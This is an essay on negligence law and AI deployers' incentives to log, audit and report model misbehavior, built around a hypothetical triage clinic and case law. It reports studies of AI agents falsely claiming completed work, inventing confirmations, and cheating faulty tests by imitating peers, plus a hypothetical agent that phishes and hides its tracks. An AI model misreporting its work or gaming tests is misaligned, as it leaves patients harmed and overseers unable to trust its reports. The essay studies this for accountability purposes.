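# How negligence standards for AI deployers shape incentives to monitor model misbehavior

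## Deployers, model misbehavior and the elements of negligence

Negligence is the branch of tort law that makes a person or firm pay for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care a prudent actor would take in the same circumstances. It applies to the use of artificial intelligence as it does to driving and surgery. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model can record what the model does, check the records and tell others what it finds, or it can leave the model unmonitored. Monitoring costs money and may produce evidence that a future opponent in court could use. Failing to monitor lets harm continue, and a court may regard it as careless in itself. Liability rules can make deployers more or less likely to monitor.

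The English lawyer Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts. Anyone asking what a duty of care requires of an organization that uses AI therefore has to reason from general tort law, economic models and neighboring fields such as data protection.

### Who can see what

A deployer here is an organization that uses an AI model built by someone else in its own operations. The developer, which the EU's AI Act calls the "provider", is the company that builds and supplies the model. The people harmed may be the deployer's customers or patients, or people who never dealt with it. Real supply chains often also include data suppliers, hosting companies and firms that build applications on another company's model.

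The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model behaved in tests before release. The deployer usually knows much more about its own work with the model, including what it wanted from a given instruction and what happened to a patient afterwards. It also has the model's outputs and, if it records them, the steps in between, such as which files the model opened and which tools it used. But it cannot see why the model acted as it did. Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional monitoring will suffice for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions), because they work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

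The person harmed usually knows the least about what the model did. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Similarly, a patient whose urgent message waits a week for an answer sees only a slow clinic. Often only the deployer could connect the instruction, the model's conduct and the injury, and only if it has kept the records.

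### What counts as misbehavior

A model misbehaves when its output or actions depart from what its deployer instructed or could properly want, including when it falsely reports its own work. This differs from ordinary error, in which a model attempts the task as instructed, gets some cases wrong and accurately reports what it did. A deployer can estimate the rate of ordinary errors in advance and plan for them.

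That rate can be high. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for low-income people. Physicians judged that 8.2% of the messages signaled a hazard. The single tool with the best balance caught 59% of those and correctly passed 59% of the harmless ones, and no tool or combination was accurate enough to sort messages without a clinician. Testing reveals such errors, which can injure people and lead to lawsuits.

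Misbehavior differs from misuse in that the wrongful aim comes from the model rather than the user. Van der Merwe and colleagues contrast misuse, such as a bad actor using a model to write a computer worm, with misbehavior, such as a model hacking into bank accounts after a user gives it an innocent goal like making money. In a security breach, an outsider exploits weak defenses to get into the deployer's systems or data, and may also cause a model to misbehave. Courts are likely to care about these distinctions. Whittaker was one of the experts who supported a July 2026 legal statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology. According to Whittaker's summary, a company that builds or deploys an AI will probably not be liable when a bad actor misuses it, unless the system was plainly dangerous. The company will probably be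 liable when the AI causes harm by acting on its own, provided the harm was foreseeable.

The definition does not depend on what a model intends. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false reports without any theory of motive. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the model had done. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread, although reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read and all the material fitted within the model's working memory. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the model explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Runs with false claims missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened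 every file. The researchers used only five scenarios and deliberately made them demanding, so the percentages do not apply to office work in general. The method of comparing reports with transcripts does carry over, since the final report alone would not have shown whether the model had done the review it described.

Similar conduct occurs outside file review. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that, in a test booking task, reported a payment confirmation that had never appeared on the screen and then made calendar entries for the unconfirmed reservation. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions in which software developers worked with AI agents, and identified 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had reported its own work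 inaccurately in 22.6% of these episodes and written faulty code in 17.8%. Where the conversation showed the problem being fixed, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of cases. Because the study counts only problems that developers objected to, it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed, which matter most to a deployer deciding whether to monitor.

Misbehavior can also spread between AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. The rate was 94% among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% when the record held only honest work. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected all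 but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so how often cheating starts to spread this way in ordinary business use remains unknown. For a deployer, the result is still a reason not to rely on testing a model alone before purchase, since the same model may behave differently among others.

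### Logging, auditing and reporting

Monitoring means keeping logs of what a model does and reviewing them, continuously or in periodic audits. It helps to distinguish logging, reviewing and reporting, because a deployer can log without reviewing, or review without reporting, and each burdens the deployer in a different way.

Logging means automatically storing inputs, outputs and intermediate steps, which prevents harm only if someone reads the logs. It costs little per message, but a clinic's logs contain medical details and need their own protection.

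Auditing means reading the logs and comparing the model's account with what it did. It mainly requires skilled time, and the amount depends on how much the auditor reads. In the study by Basu and colleagues, a screening setup that caught 85.5% of hazards sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician, which saves little time compared with having clinicians read everything. A periodic audit of a sample takes far less time and suits a different purpose, finding recurring faults. It still requires logs, because without them the auditor has only the model's own account as evidence of whether it made a check.

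Reporting means telling the developer, a regulator or the people affected about a failure. Writing the report takes little work. The greater burden is that patients who learn of the failure may sue and a regulator may open an inquiry. Much of the benefit goes to other organizations that use the same model and to their patients. Some laws require deployers to report "serious incidents", though each law defines the term differently.

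### The elements of negligence

The Taskforce's statement takes the view that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its acts as an employer is for an employee's. An injured person cannot sue the model and has to show that people or organizations were at fault. In a case against a deployer, that means fault in how it chose, used or supervised the model.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, set out four elements a plaintiff must establish: duty, breach, causation and injury (which English lawyers usually call damage). They found that every US state follows this scheme, with perhaps two exceptions.

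Duty is seldom hard to establish when someone suffers physical harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract. Duties to avoid emotional harm are narrower. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, courts should widen these duties and also cover economic loss.

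Breach is a failure to take reasonable care. Courts look to safety statutes, industry standards and custom, and some apply the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss it would prevent. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that this inquiry tends to be narrow. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. If courts treat AI the same way, they will ask whether a clinic checked its model but rarely whether it should have used one. According to Whittaker, a professional may be negligent under English law for failing to test or validate AI outputs, but could also be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

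To prove causation in a case about monitoring, the patient has to show that the model's conduct led to the injury, for instance because a wrong mark delayed treatment, and that reasonable care by the deployer would have prevented it. If a reasonable audit would have missed the fault, skipping the audit did not cause the injury. Weil gives the example of an agent that is told to start a profitable internet business and sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks so well that reasonable care by the user would neither prevent nor detect it. The user is then not liable in negligence. The victims can seek compensation only from the developer, and they may be unable to prove any specific lapse on its part.

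Courts have ways to ease the burden of proof. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce sees no reason in principle, in the final version of its statement, why a claimant could not rely on "material contribution" in AI cases. Under that rule, when several parties' breaches of duty together produce one harm, a claimant may need to show only that a given party's breach materially contributed to it. Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a malfunction doctrine from product liability, under which the way a product failed can itself be evidence that something was wrong with it.

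A negligence claim requires damage. A clinic that never audits its model is not liable in negligence if the model happens to be sound, however careless the clinic was. The threat of liability therefore influences a deployer only to the extent that the deployer expects harm to occur and somebody to notice it, connect it to the model and sue.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care. This standard applies mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out model legislation that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophes they cause. English law also imposes duties that an organization cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients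 safely. Mishcon de Reya report the Taskforce's view that a hospital is likely to be liable if an AI causes harm of the kind the hospital had to guard against, even if using the AI was not negligent.

In the simplest economic model, strict liability produces no more care than negligence. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h for the harm. The socially optimal level of care minimizes the total x + p(x)h. A strictly liable firm pays both parts of that sum, so it chooses the optimal level. Suppose a court applying negligence sets the required care at that same level. A firm that meets the standard pays only x, while a firm that falls short saves a little on care but becomes liable for the whole expected harm. Because falling short raises its total cost, a firm facing negligence also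 chooses the optimal level.

The equivalence between strict liability and negligence depends on what the court can observe. Under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm, but under negligence it must also determine the right level of care and observe the care the firm took. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver glances in the mirror. A court cannot observe this and so cannot include it in the standard, which leaves a driver who is liable only for negligence with too little reason to do it, whereas a strictly liable driver gains from every accident avoided. Much of monitoring is similarly hard to observe. A court may be able to establish that a clinic bought logging software, but it will find it harder to tell how attentively anyone read the logs.

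Negligence also does less than strict liability to limit how much of an activity a firm undertakes. A clinic that takes due care bears only the cost of that care for each further message it gives the model, while patients bear any remaining harm. Shavell shows that a firm in this position will do too much of the activity. Under strict liability, it would pay for the remaining harm and would consider it when deciding how much work to give the model.

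### The clinic

A clinic buys a model from a developer and uses it to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The model also records the checks it made on each message, such as looking up the patient's medication. It may have a fault that makes it mark some urgent messages as routine and record checks it never made. The wrong marks alone could pass for ordinary error, but the invented checks are misbehavior, and they make the records look in order. The clinic owes its patients only the ordinary duty of reasonable care. All the figures are invented.

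| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages sorted each year | 100,000 |
| Chance that the model is faulty | 20% |
| Patients harmed each year by a faulty model | 20 |
| Harm to each of those patients | $50,000 |
| Cost of logging plus an audit, which reveals the fault if there is one | $60,000 |
| Cost of repair | $200,000 |
| Share of the harm that repair prevents | 90% |

Before spending the $60,000, the clinic cannot tell whether its model is sound. Does the law make it cheaper for the clinic to check the model than to leave it unchecked?

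## When reasonable care requires monitoring

The answer depends first on whether a court would consider it careless to skip the audit. The usual American test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about an unattended barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in her hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Judge Hand (1947) reasoned that an owner's duty to guard against such accidents depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Under this test, known as the Hand formula, the owner is negligent if B is less than P × L.

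In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, the barge's attendant could not have kept it at the pier, because the men handling the lines would probably have ignored him. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called for help, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. Judge Learned Hand therefore let the owner recover its collision losses in full but only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking. A deployer is in much the same position, because it cannot prevent faults in a model it did not build but may be able to notice one in time to limit the harm.

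Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbor where crews were always shifting barges. He did not require a constant watch, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison," though a storm warning would have called for a closer watch.

### The clinic's calculation

An audit prevents no harm by itself. It is worth paying for only because the clinic can then repair a model that proves faulty. A faulty model does $1 million of harm a year, and finding the fault lets the clinic spend $200,000 on a repair that avoids $900,000 of it. Since the chance of a fault is 20%, the expected benefit of the audit, after paying for any repair, is

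0.2 × ($900,000 − $200,000) = $140,000.

The audit costs $60,000, so omitting it is negligent under the Hand formula. Repairing the model without checking it first would cost the clinic $200,000 for certain and prevent an expected 0.2 × $900,000 = $180,000 of harm, so reasonable care does not require it. The audit saves money because the clinic then pays for the repair only in the one case in five where the model needs it.

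Suppose that every harmed patient sues and wins. A clinic that skips the audit then expects to pay $180,000 in damages for harm that an audit and repair would have prevented. A clinic that audits expects to spend $60,000 plus 0.2 × $200,000, or $100,000 in total, and owes nothing for the remaining harm because it took reasonable care. Auditing is therefore cheaper by $80,000. But some patients will never learn why their treatment came late, so not every harmed patient will sue. Whether a firm can gain by not knowing about its model's faults is a separate question.

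With the other figures held fixed, the audit is no longer worth its cost if the chance of a fault falls below about 8.6%, or if the harm to each patient falls below about $27,800. If the chance of a fault exceeds 70%, the clinic does better to repair the model at once, since the audit would mostly confirm what the clinic already suspects. In a clinic with a tenth of the messages, a faulty model would do only $90,000 of preventable harm a year, which is less than the repair costs, so an audit would be useless unless the clinic had a cheaper remedy, such as switching the model off.

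These figures cover a single year. If a repair lasts two years, even repairing without an audit becomes worth its cost, although auditing first is still cheaper. Judges and juries seldom have numbers this exact, so they make rough estimates of the same quantities.

### How much of the log to read

So far we have assumed that the audit always finds the fault. A real auditor reads only a sample of messages and may miss it. Suppose logging costs $30,000, comparing one message with the log of what the model did costs $100, and a faulty model reports a check it didn't do in one message out of a hundred. If the auditor reads n messages chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false report is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

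| Messages read | Chance of finding the fault | Expected benefit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | $89,000 | $40,000 |
| 300 | 95% | $133,000 | $60,000 |
| 600 | 99.8% | $140,000 | $90,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | $140,000 | $10,030,000 |

Reading 600 messages instead of 300 costs another $30,000 and adds less than $7,000 in expected benefit, so a clinic that stops at 300 is not negligent.

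The number of messages an auditor must read also depends on what the auditor looks for. In this example, only one message in 5,000 leads to an injured patient. An auditor who searched for injuries alone would have about a 6% chance of finding one among 300 messages, and would need to read about 15,000 to have a 95% chance. Invented checks reveal the same fault and are far more common. When misbehavior leaves frequent traces, an auditor can therefore detect it by reading relatively few messages, even if it rarely causes harm. This strengthens the case for a duty to look.

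### When nobody else monitors

The clinic may reply that no other clinic audits its model. A similar defense failed in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a case about two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs lacked radio receivers that would have brought them storm warnings in time to seek shelter. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, but adequate sets were cheap and reasonably reliable, and they could protect barges from a great danger. Judge Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires (excerpted in Whitney).

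Custom still counts as evidence of reasonable care. If many similar clinics audit their models, a court can infer that auditing is affordable, and a clinic that does not audit will have trouble explaining why. If none do, the clinic can argue that auditing is harder or less useful than it looks.

Custom protects professionals more than it protects tug owners. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that English courts judge a professional by what a reasonable body of the profession would have done, and that this standard changes as practice changes. Many American states likewise judge doctors mainly by the customs of other doctors. A doctor who relied on the model's mark could invoke this rule. The rule fits less well when the complaint is about how the clinic, as an organization, ran software it had bought.

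### The precautions a plaintiff can choose

The calculation above treats the $60,000 audit as the only available precaution, but in a lawsuit the patient chooses which precaution to argue about. *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (Guttel, 2007) cites the rule that a plaintiff must identify a precaution the defendant did not take, and show that it would have prevented the injury and was reasonable to require. The American law professor Mark Grady put the plaintiff's choice of precaution at the center of his theory of negligence. The court considers the particular omission that the plaintiff pleads, rather than working out the best overall level of care and comparing the defendant's conduct with it.

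By the time of a lawsuit, the patient's lawyer knows what went wrong and can look for the cheapest measure that would have caught it. If the model reported medication checks it never made, the lawyer could argue that the clinic should have run a short program to compare the reported checks with the medical-records system's list of opened files, without having to argue for a full audit. If that program would have cost $2,000, the clinic would struggle to argue that the burden was too great, even if it had sensibly spent its money on another form of review. To protect itself from such claims, a deployer has to identify cheap checks in advance.

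Grady's *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (1994) explains why courts are so unforgiving about routine lapses. Some precautions, such as buying logging software, are lasting, but others, such as reading the logs every week, must be repeated constantly. Anyone who must repeat a task indefinitely will sometimes forget it, and preventing every lapse would cost more than it saves. A sensible clinic might therefore miss one weekly review in fifty. Yet if that missed review leads to a patient being harmed, a court will normally find negligence, even though the clinic completed the other forty-nine. Courts can seldom observe a defendant's overall record of compliance, so they treat a single proven lapse as a breach, which brings negligence close to strict liability for precautions that must be repeated.

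New safety technology can therefore increase a firm's exposure to liability. *Unavoidable Accident* (Grady 2009) observes that a person who adopts it may become more likely to be found negligent when an accident happens. Before a clinic could log its model's steps, nobody could have blamed it for failing to notice that the model had reported a check it never ran. Once the clinic has the logs, it can be blamed for forgetting to read them. It cannot avoid this exposure by refusing to buy the logging software, because a patient can plead that refusal as negligence instead. It can give itself fewer chances to forget, for instance by running an automatic comparison every night, but someone still has to respond when the comparison finds a discrepancy.

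The patient has to prove the lapse, which limits this near-strict liability when care is hard to observe, as with the driver's glances in the mirror in Shavell's example. A missed weekly review may leave a gap in the clinic's records, but an inattentive review can leave the same signature as a careful one.

### Can a deployer foresee and catch the failure?

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued that negligence law is poorly suited to AI tools that help people make decisions. Negligence covers risks that a reasonable person could foresee. People often use AI because it finds patterns they cannot see, which also makes them unable to tell when a particular answer is wrong. Selbst added that people have a limited capacity to supervise machines, even when they know errors occur.

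Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses the Hand formula to explain the difficulty. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find tumors from image patterns too faint for any doctor to see. Because no doctor can verify the result by eye, the burden of checking, B, approaches infinity, and on one view the hospital cannot be negligent for failing to check.

Human reviewers may also defer to the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it toward a blocked exit, past a clearly marked safe route, although the robot had already malfunctioned in front of them. Attention also fades when a person passively watches a system that nearly always works, so a clinic employee who approves hundreds of correct marks each day would have trouble noticing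 a wrong one.

Similarly, spot checks can miss errors that begin partway through a document. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of how a language model chooses its next words and applies it to a legal brief. In the example, the language model produces six correct passages in a row and then invents a court decision. A lawyer who finds the opening paragraphs sound may relax just before the invented decision appears. The mathematical model reduces the language model to one simplified component, with numbers chosen by hand, so the example shows a possible pattern of failure but not how common it is.

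These arguments are stronger against a duty to catch every individual error than against a duty to look for recurring faults. Grady's *Causation and Foreseeability* (2011) explains that courts excuse defendants for accidents nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But a defendant can generally be liable if the kind of accident was foreseeable, even if the particular accident was not. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of harm from autonomous acts fits this rule. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it makes an exception only where "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The clinic cannot predict which patient's message the model will mishandle, but it can predict that a model may report work it has not done, because Smyth and colleagues, among others, have published evidence of this. Restrepo and colleagues make the same argument about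 invented legal citations. A new form of misbehavior would still fall outside the clinic's duty until someone had reported it.

Random sampling avoids the mistake of the lawyer who reads only the opening paragraphs. An auditor who draws messages at random from the whole year's log is as likely to pick a late failure as an early one. Sampling will not protect a patient whose message goes unread, but it can reveal a persistent fault before the model harms many others.

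A deployer can also check results without understanding how the model reached them. For example, a clerk can verify whether the model opened a patient's medication record. In Htin's tumor example, the doctor cannot see the patterns the model detects, but the hospital can compare the model's findings with later scans and biopsies. These comparisons come too late to help the first patients, and they work poorly for rare conditions, where the hospital would wait years for enough cases. Even so, checking results keeps B far below infinity for many ordinary uses.

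Automation bias affects the design of the review more than the duty to review. Htin proposes "friction roles", which require the human to do some active work before accepting the machine's answer. For example, a judge might have to write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. The clinic could have a nurse sort a sample of messages without seeing the model's marks and then compare the two sets. Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around what people can do. This follows from the Hand formula, which values a precaution only by the harm it prevents, because a reviewer who approves everything prevents very little harm.

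### Supervising an agent

Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that employers can rarely monitor a human agent completely, because doing so costs too much or requires the skills they hired the agent for. Employers rely instead on continuing supervision and periodic performance reviews. Their inability to monitor everything does not legally excuse them from supervising. An employer that carelessly selects or supervises an employee can be liable for negligent supervision when the employee injures someone.

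Liability for negligent supervision rests on the employer's own fault, so it avoids the obstacle to vicarious liability for an AI system. The analogy between a model and an employee is imperfect, because many American courts allow the claim only if the employee committed a tort, and a model cannot commit one. A patient would do better to plead ordinary negligence by the clinic and use the employment cases to show what reasonable supervision looks like.

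Ramakrishnan gives a reason to focus on the firm's conduct rather than the model's. A user might show signs of being suicidal in a conversation with one of a company's models, then ask a different model about tall buildings nearby a week later. The second model has no access to the first conversation and might seem to have behaved reasonably, but the company could have monitored both conversations. A deployer that runs several models can likewise notice patterns across them.

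Kolt has doubts about conventional monitoring, so he considers using other AI agents as monitors. This could make review much cheaper, and under the Hand formula, reasonable care more readily requires a precaution that costs less. But the monitoring agents can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, so a careful deployer would still need to test them against a sample that people had read.

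### What courts and regulators have decided

The Taskforce's statement contains the most direct guidance for deployers in English law, although it does not bind courts. A&O Shearman reports that, in the Taskforce's view, a professional who does not oversee an AI system's outputs at all is likely to be negligent, as is one who fails to investigate a system before using it, particularly if the system is new or comes from an untested supplier. According to Freshfields, when a system acts on its own, much depends on its level of autonomy and on how closely the firm supervised it or should have supervised it. This guidance does not specify how many messages a clinic must read, but it gives little support to a clinic that reads none.

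According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce similarly suggests that when a chatbot makes a false statement, courts should look for carelessness in its design, testing and deployment, not in the false output itself. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, came close to inferring carelessness from the wrong answer. The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own words, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not identify a particular check that the airline should have made. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other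 courts.

The US Federal Trade Commission was more specific about monitoring in its 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on these matches followed customers, searched them or accused them in public. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or regularly measured the rate of false matches afterwards. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that included a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

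The Commission brought that case under a ban on unfair business practices, not under negligence law, but the two involve a comparable weighing. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The settlement is not a court's ruling on what the law requires, but it shows that a regulator treated failing to measure errors after deployment as a wrong separate from failing to test beforehand, and that it held the company using the system responsible.

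More recent rulings concern lawyers who filed AI-written documents without checking them. Restrepo and colleagues discuss *Coomer v. Lindell*, in which a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief, and *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 decision of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judges applied existing professional duties and needed no new rule for AI. In *United States v. Cohen*, however, the court imposed no sanctions because it did not find bad faith. Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes and requires no understanding of how the model works, so these are the easiest examples of a duty to verify. They are less helpful for deciding whether a clinic must search a year of logs for a fault that nobody has noticed.

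### Harm that is only financial

Even a plainly careless deployer may owe nothing if its model causes pure economic loss, meaning it costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property. Ramakrishnan cites the classic New York case *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money after relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client's finances. The lender could not recover the money from the accountants because it had no contract or other special relationship with them. English law has a similar limit. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the Taskforce's draft requires a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility toward the claimant.

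The customer in *Moffatt* lost only money, but he was dealing directly with the airline and relied on what its chatbot told him. A stranger who loses only money is in a weaker position. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that, while buying party supplies, starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds them. Under the orthodox rule, the victim has no negligence claim against a user or developer who was merely careless.

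Because of this limit, liability encourages less care than would benefit society. In the Hand formula, L can include every loss that a precaution would prevent, but a deployer deciding what to spend on monitoring will count only the losses it may have to pay for. Suppose the clinic's faulty model cost 20 strangers $50,000 each in lost money instead of injuring 20 patients. The $60,000 audit would still prevent, on average, $80,000 more in losses than it cost. But the clinic would usually owe the strangers nothing, so negligence law would give it no reason to pay for the audit.

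## Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and whether ignorance pays

Under the Hand formula, the clinic is careless if it skips the $60,000 audit. A clinic that never looked may reply that it knew of no fault in its model. Whether that reply works depends on the kind of knowledge the law requires. Actual knowledge is what a deployer knew about a failure. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats the deployer as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. Lawyers often say "notice" instead of "knowledge". IRMI's insurance glossary entry *Constructive Notice* calls the idea a legal fiction, because a court attributes to someone facts that the person may never have learned.

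Many of the leading cases concern slippery floors. In *Gordon v. American Museum of Natural History* (1986), a visitor slipped on a piece of paper on the museum's steps. According to the law firm RMFW Law, New York's highest court held that an owner has constructive notice of a defect only if the defect is visible and apparent and has existed long enough for employees to find and fix it. A failure to inspect can help establish constructive notice, but awareness of a general condition is not enough. New York Appellate Digest's *General Awareness of a Recurrent Condition Does Not Amount to Constructive Notice* (2016) reports a case in which a woman said she slipped on water dripping from a ceiling. The defendant won without a trial, and the court noted that general awareness of a recurring problem is not notice of a particular instance of it.

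By that reasoning, a clinic that has read research on models inventing their own checks does not yet have notice that its own model does so. But the research makes an audit more worthwhile, and a clinic that then does not inspect its model is in a weaker position.

Hospital cases are closer to the clinic's situation. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court made hospitals directly liable for their own organizational failures, a doctrine called corporate negligence. A later Pennsylvania court opinion lists the four duties *Thompson* imposed, which include overseeing everyone who practices medicine in the hospital and enforcing adequate rules. The patient must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the failing that caused the harm. A model does not practice medicine in the legal sense, so a court could apply these cases only by analogy.

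### Three clinics

A clinic that never logged what its model did has no actual knowledge of the fault. If liability required actual knowledge, the hospital that supervised its staff least would be the safest from lawsuits. A Pennsylvania county court addressed this problem in an opinion published by the Lycoming Law Association (2013). The patients had no evidence that the hospital knew its nurses were ignoring its policies, but the judge observed that courts have imposed constructive notice where the alleged wrong is a failure to oversee. The clinic's ignorance likewise results from its own failure to keep logs. A patient suing the clinic must still show what the logs would have revealed, which is hard when none exist. One way is to run the same model again on a sample of old messages, if the developer still offers that version.

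A clinic that logged all of its model's activity but never read the logs still had the evidence. The clinic might rely on *Nellenback*, a New York case in which the plaintiff alleged that a county caseworker had abused him as a child. Lippes' *Court of Appeals Requires Some Evidence of Constructive Notice* reports that an intermediate court ruled for the county. That court reasoned that the mere possibility of reviewing the caseworker's notes more thoroughly and regularly did not show that the county should have known. The state's highest court also ruled for the county, by 6 to 1. But a caseworker who abuses a child is unlikely to record it in his notes, so reading them might have revealed nothing. The clinic's logs automatically record which files the model opened, regardless of what the model reported. A patient's expert who read a sample of 300 messages would very probably find a check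 that the model claimed to have made but had not. The patient can therefore prove what a reasonable review would have found by having the expert conduct one.

The clinic's own rules can also count against it. Amundsen Davis' *Seventh Circuit Opinion Focuses on Employee Handbook* describes a sexual harassment case against Stratosphere, the employer. A low-level supervisor saw the harassment and did not report it, although the handbook required her to. The federal appeals court held that the company therefore had constructive notice, because an employer "is accountable to the standard of care it created for itself". If a clinic's policy requires staff to report suspicious marks, a court might similarly treat the clinic as knowing what an employee saw and did not report. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend a vaguer policy, but a clinic with no policy at all could be accused of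 failing to oversee its model.

A clinic that read its logs, found the fault and did nothing has actual knowledge if the knowledge of the person who found the fault is attributed to the clinic. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their duties. Batas Natin's *Doctrine Of Corporate Negligence Or Corporate Responsibility* reproduces a Philippine judgment in a case where nurses reported that two pieces of gauze had gone missing during surgery. The court attributed the nurses' knowledge to the hospital's operator and called the failure to investigate and tell the patient "callous negligence". In *Krapf v. St. Luke's Hospital*, which ECRI's *Corporate Liability* summarizes, a nurse testified that her superiors had dismissed her warnings about a colleague who was killing patients. A Pennsylvania court held that this testimony established constructive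 notice.

An employee's awareness of one patient's trouble may not be enough to show that the hospital knew of a defect in its procedures. In the Pennsylvania case that quoted *Thompson*, the patient's side argued that hospital staff had recognized his decline and failed to act. According to Bordas Law's *Superior Court Reaffirms That Corporate Negligence Contemplates a Kind of Systemic Negligence*, the hospital replied that nothing in the record showed that it knew of such a defect itself. Similarly, a receptionist who notices one odd mark has probably not given the clinic knowledge of a recurring fault, but an audit report that counts invented checks gives it that knowledge.

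Knowledge also changes how the Hand formula applies. Reasonable care does not require the clinic to repair a model it has not checked, but once an audit reveals the fault, the clinic knows that a $200,000 repair would prevent $900,000 of harm. If it then does nothing, it is plainly negligent. A clinic that never checked can argue that it acted reasonably given what it knew.

### When the court considers only what the firm knew

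*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) studies whether that argument should succeed. It models a firm that does not know whether its activity is dangerous and can pay to find out before deciding how much to spend on care. The information is worth buying for society if matching care to the danger saves more than the information costs. A strictly liable firm bears every cost its choices affect, so it makes both decisions correctly. Under negligence, the result depends on whether the court considers the firm's decision to inform itself or only the care it took afterwards.

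In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) restate Shavell's analysis and add insurance. They distinguish the social value of information, which counts costs to everyone, from its private value, which counts only the firm's gains and losses. They also stress that information prevents harm only if the firm has it before choosing its level of care. If a clinic first reads its logs after a patient sues, what it learns is useful for the lawsuit but comes too late to help that patient.

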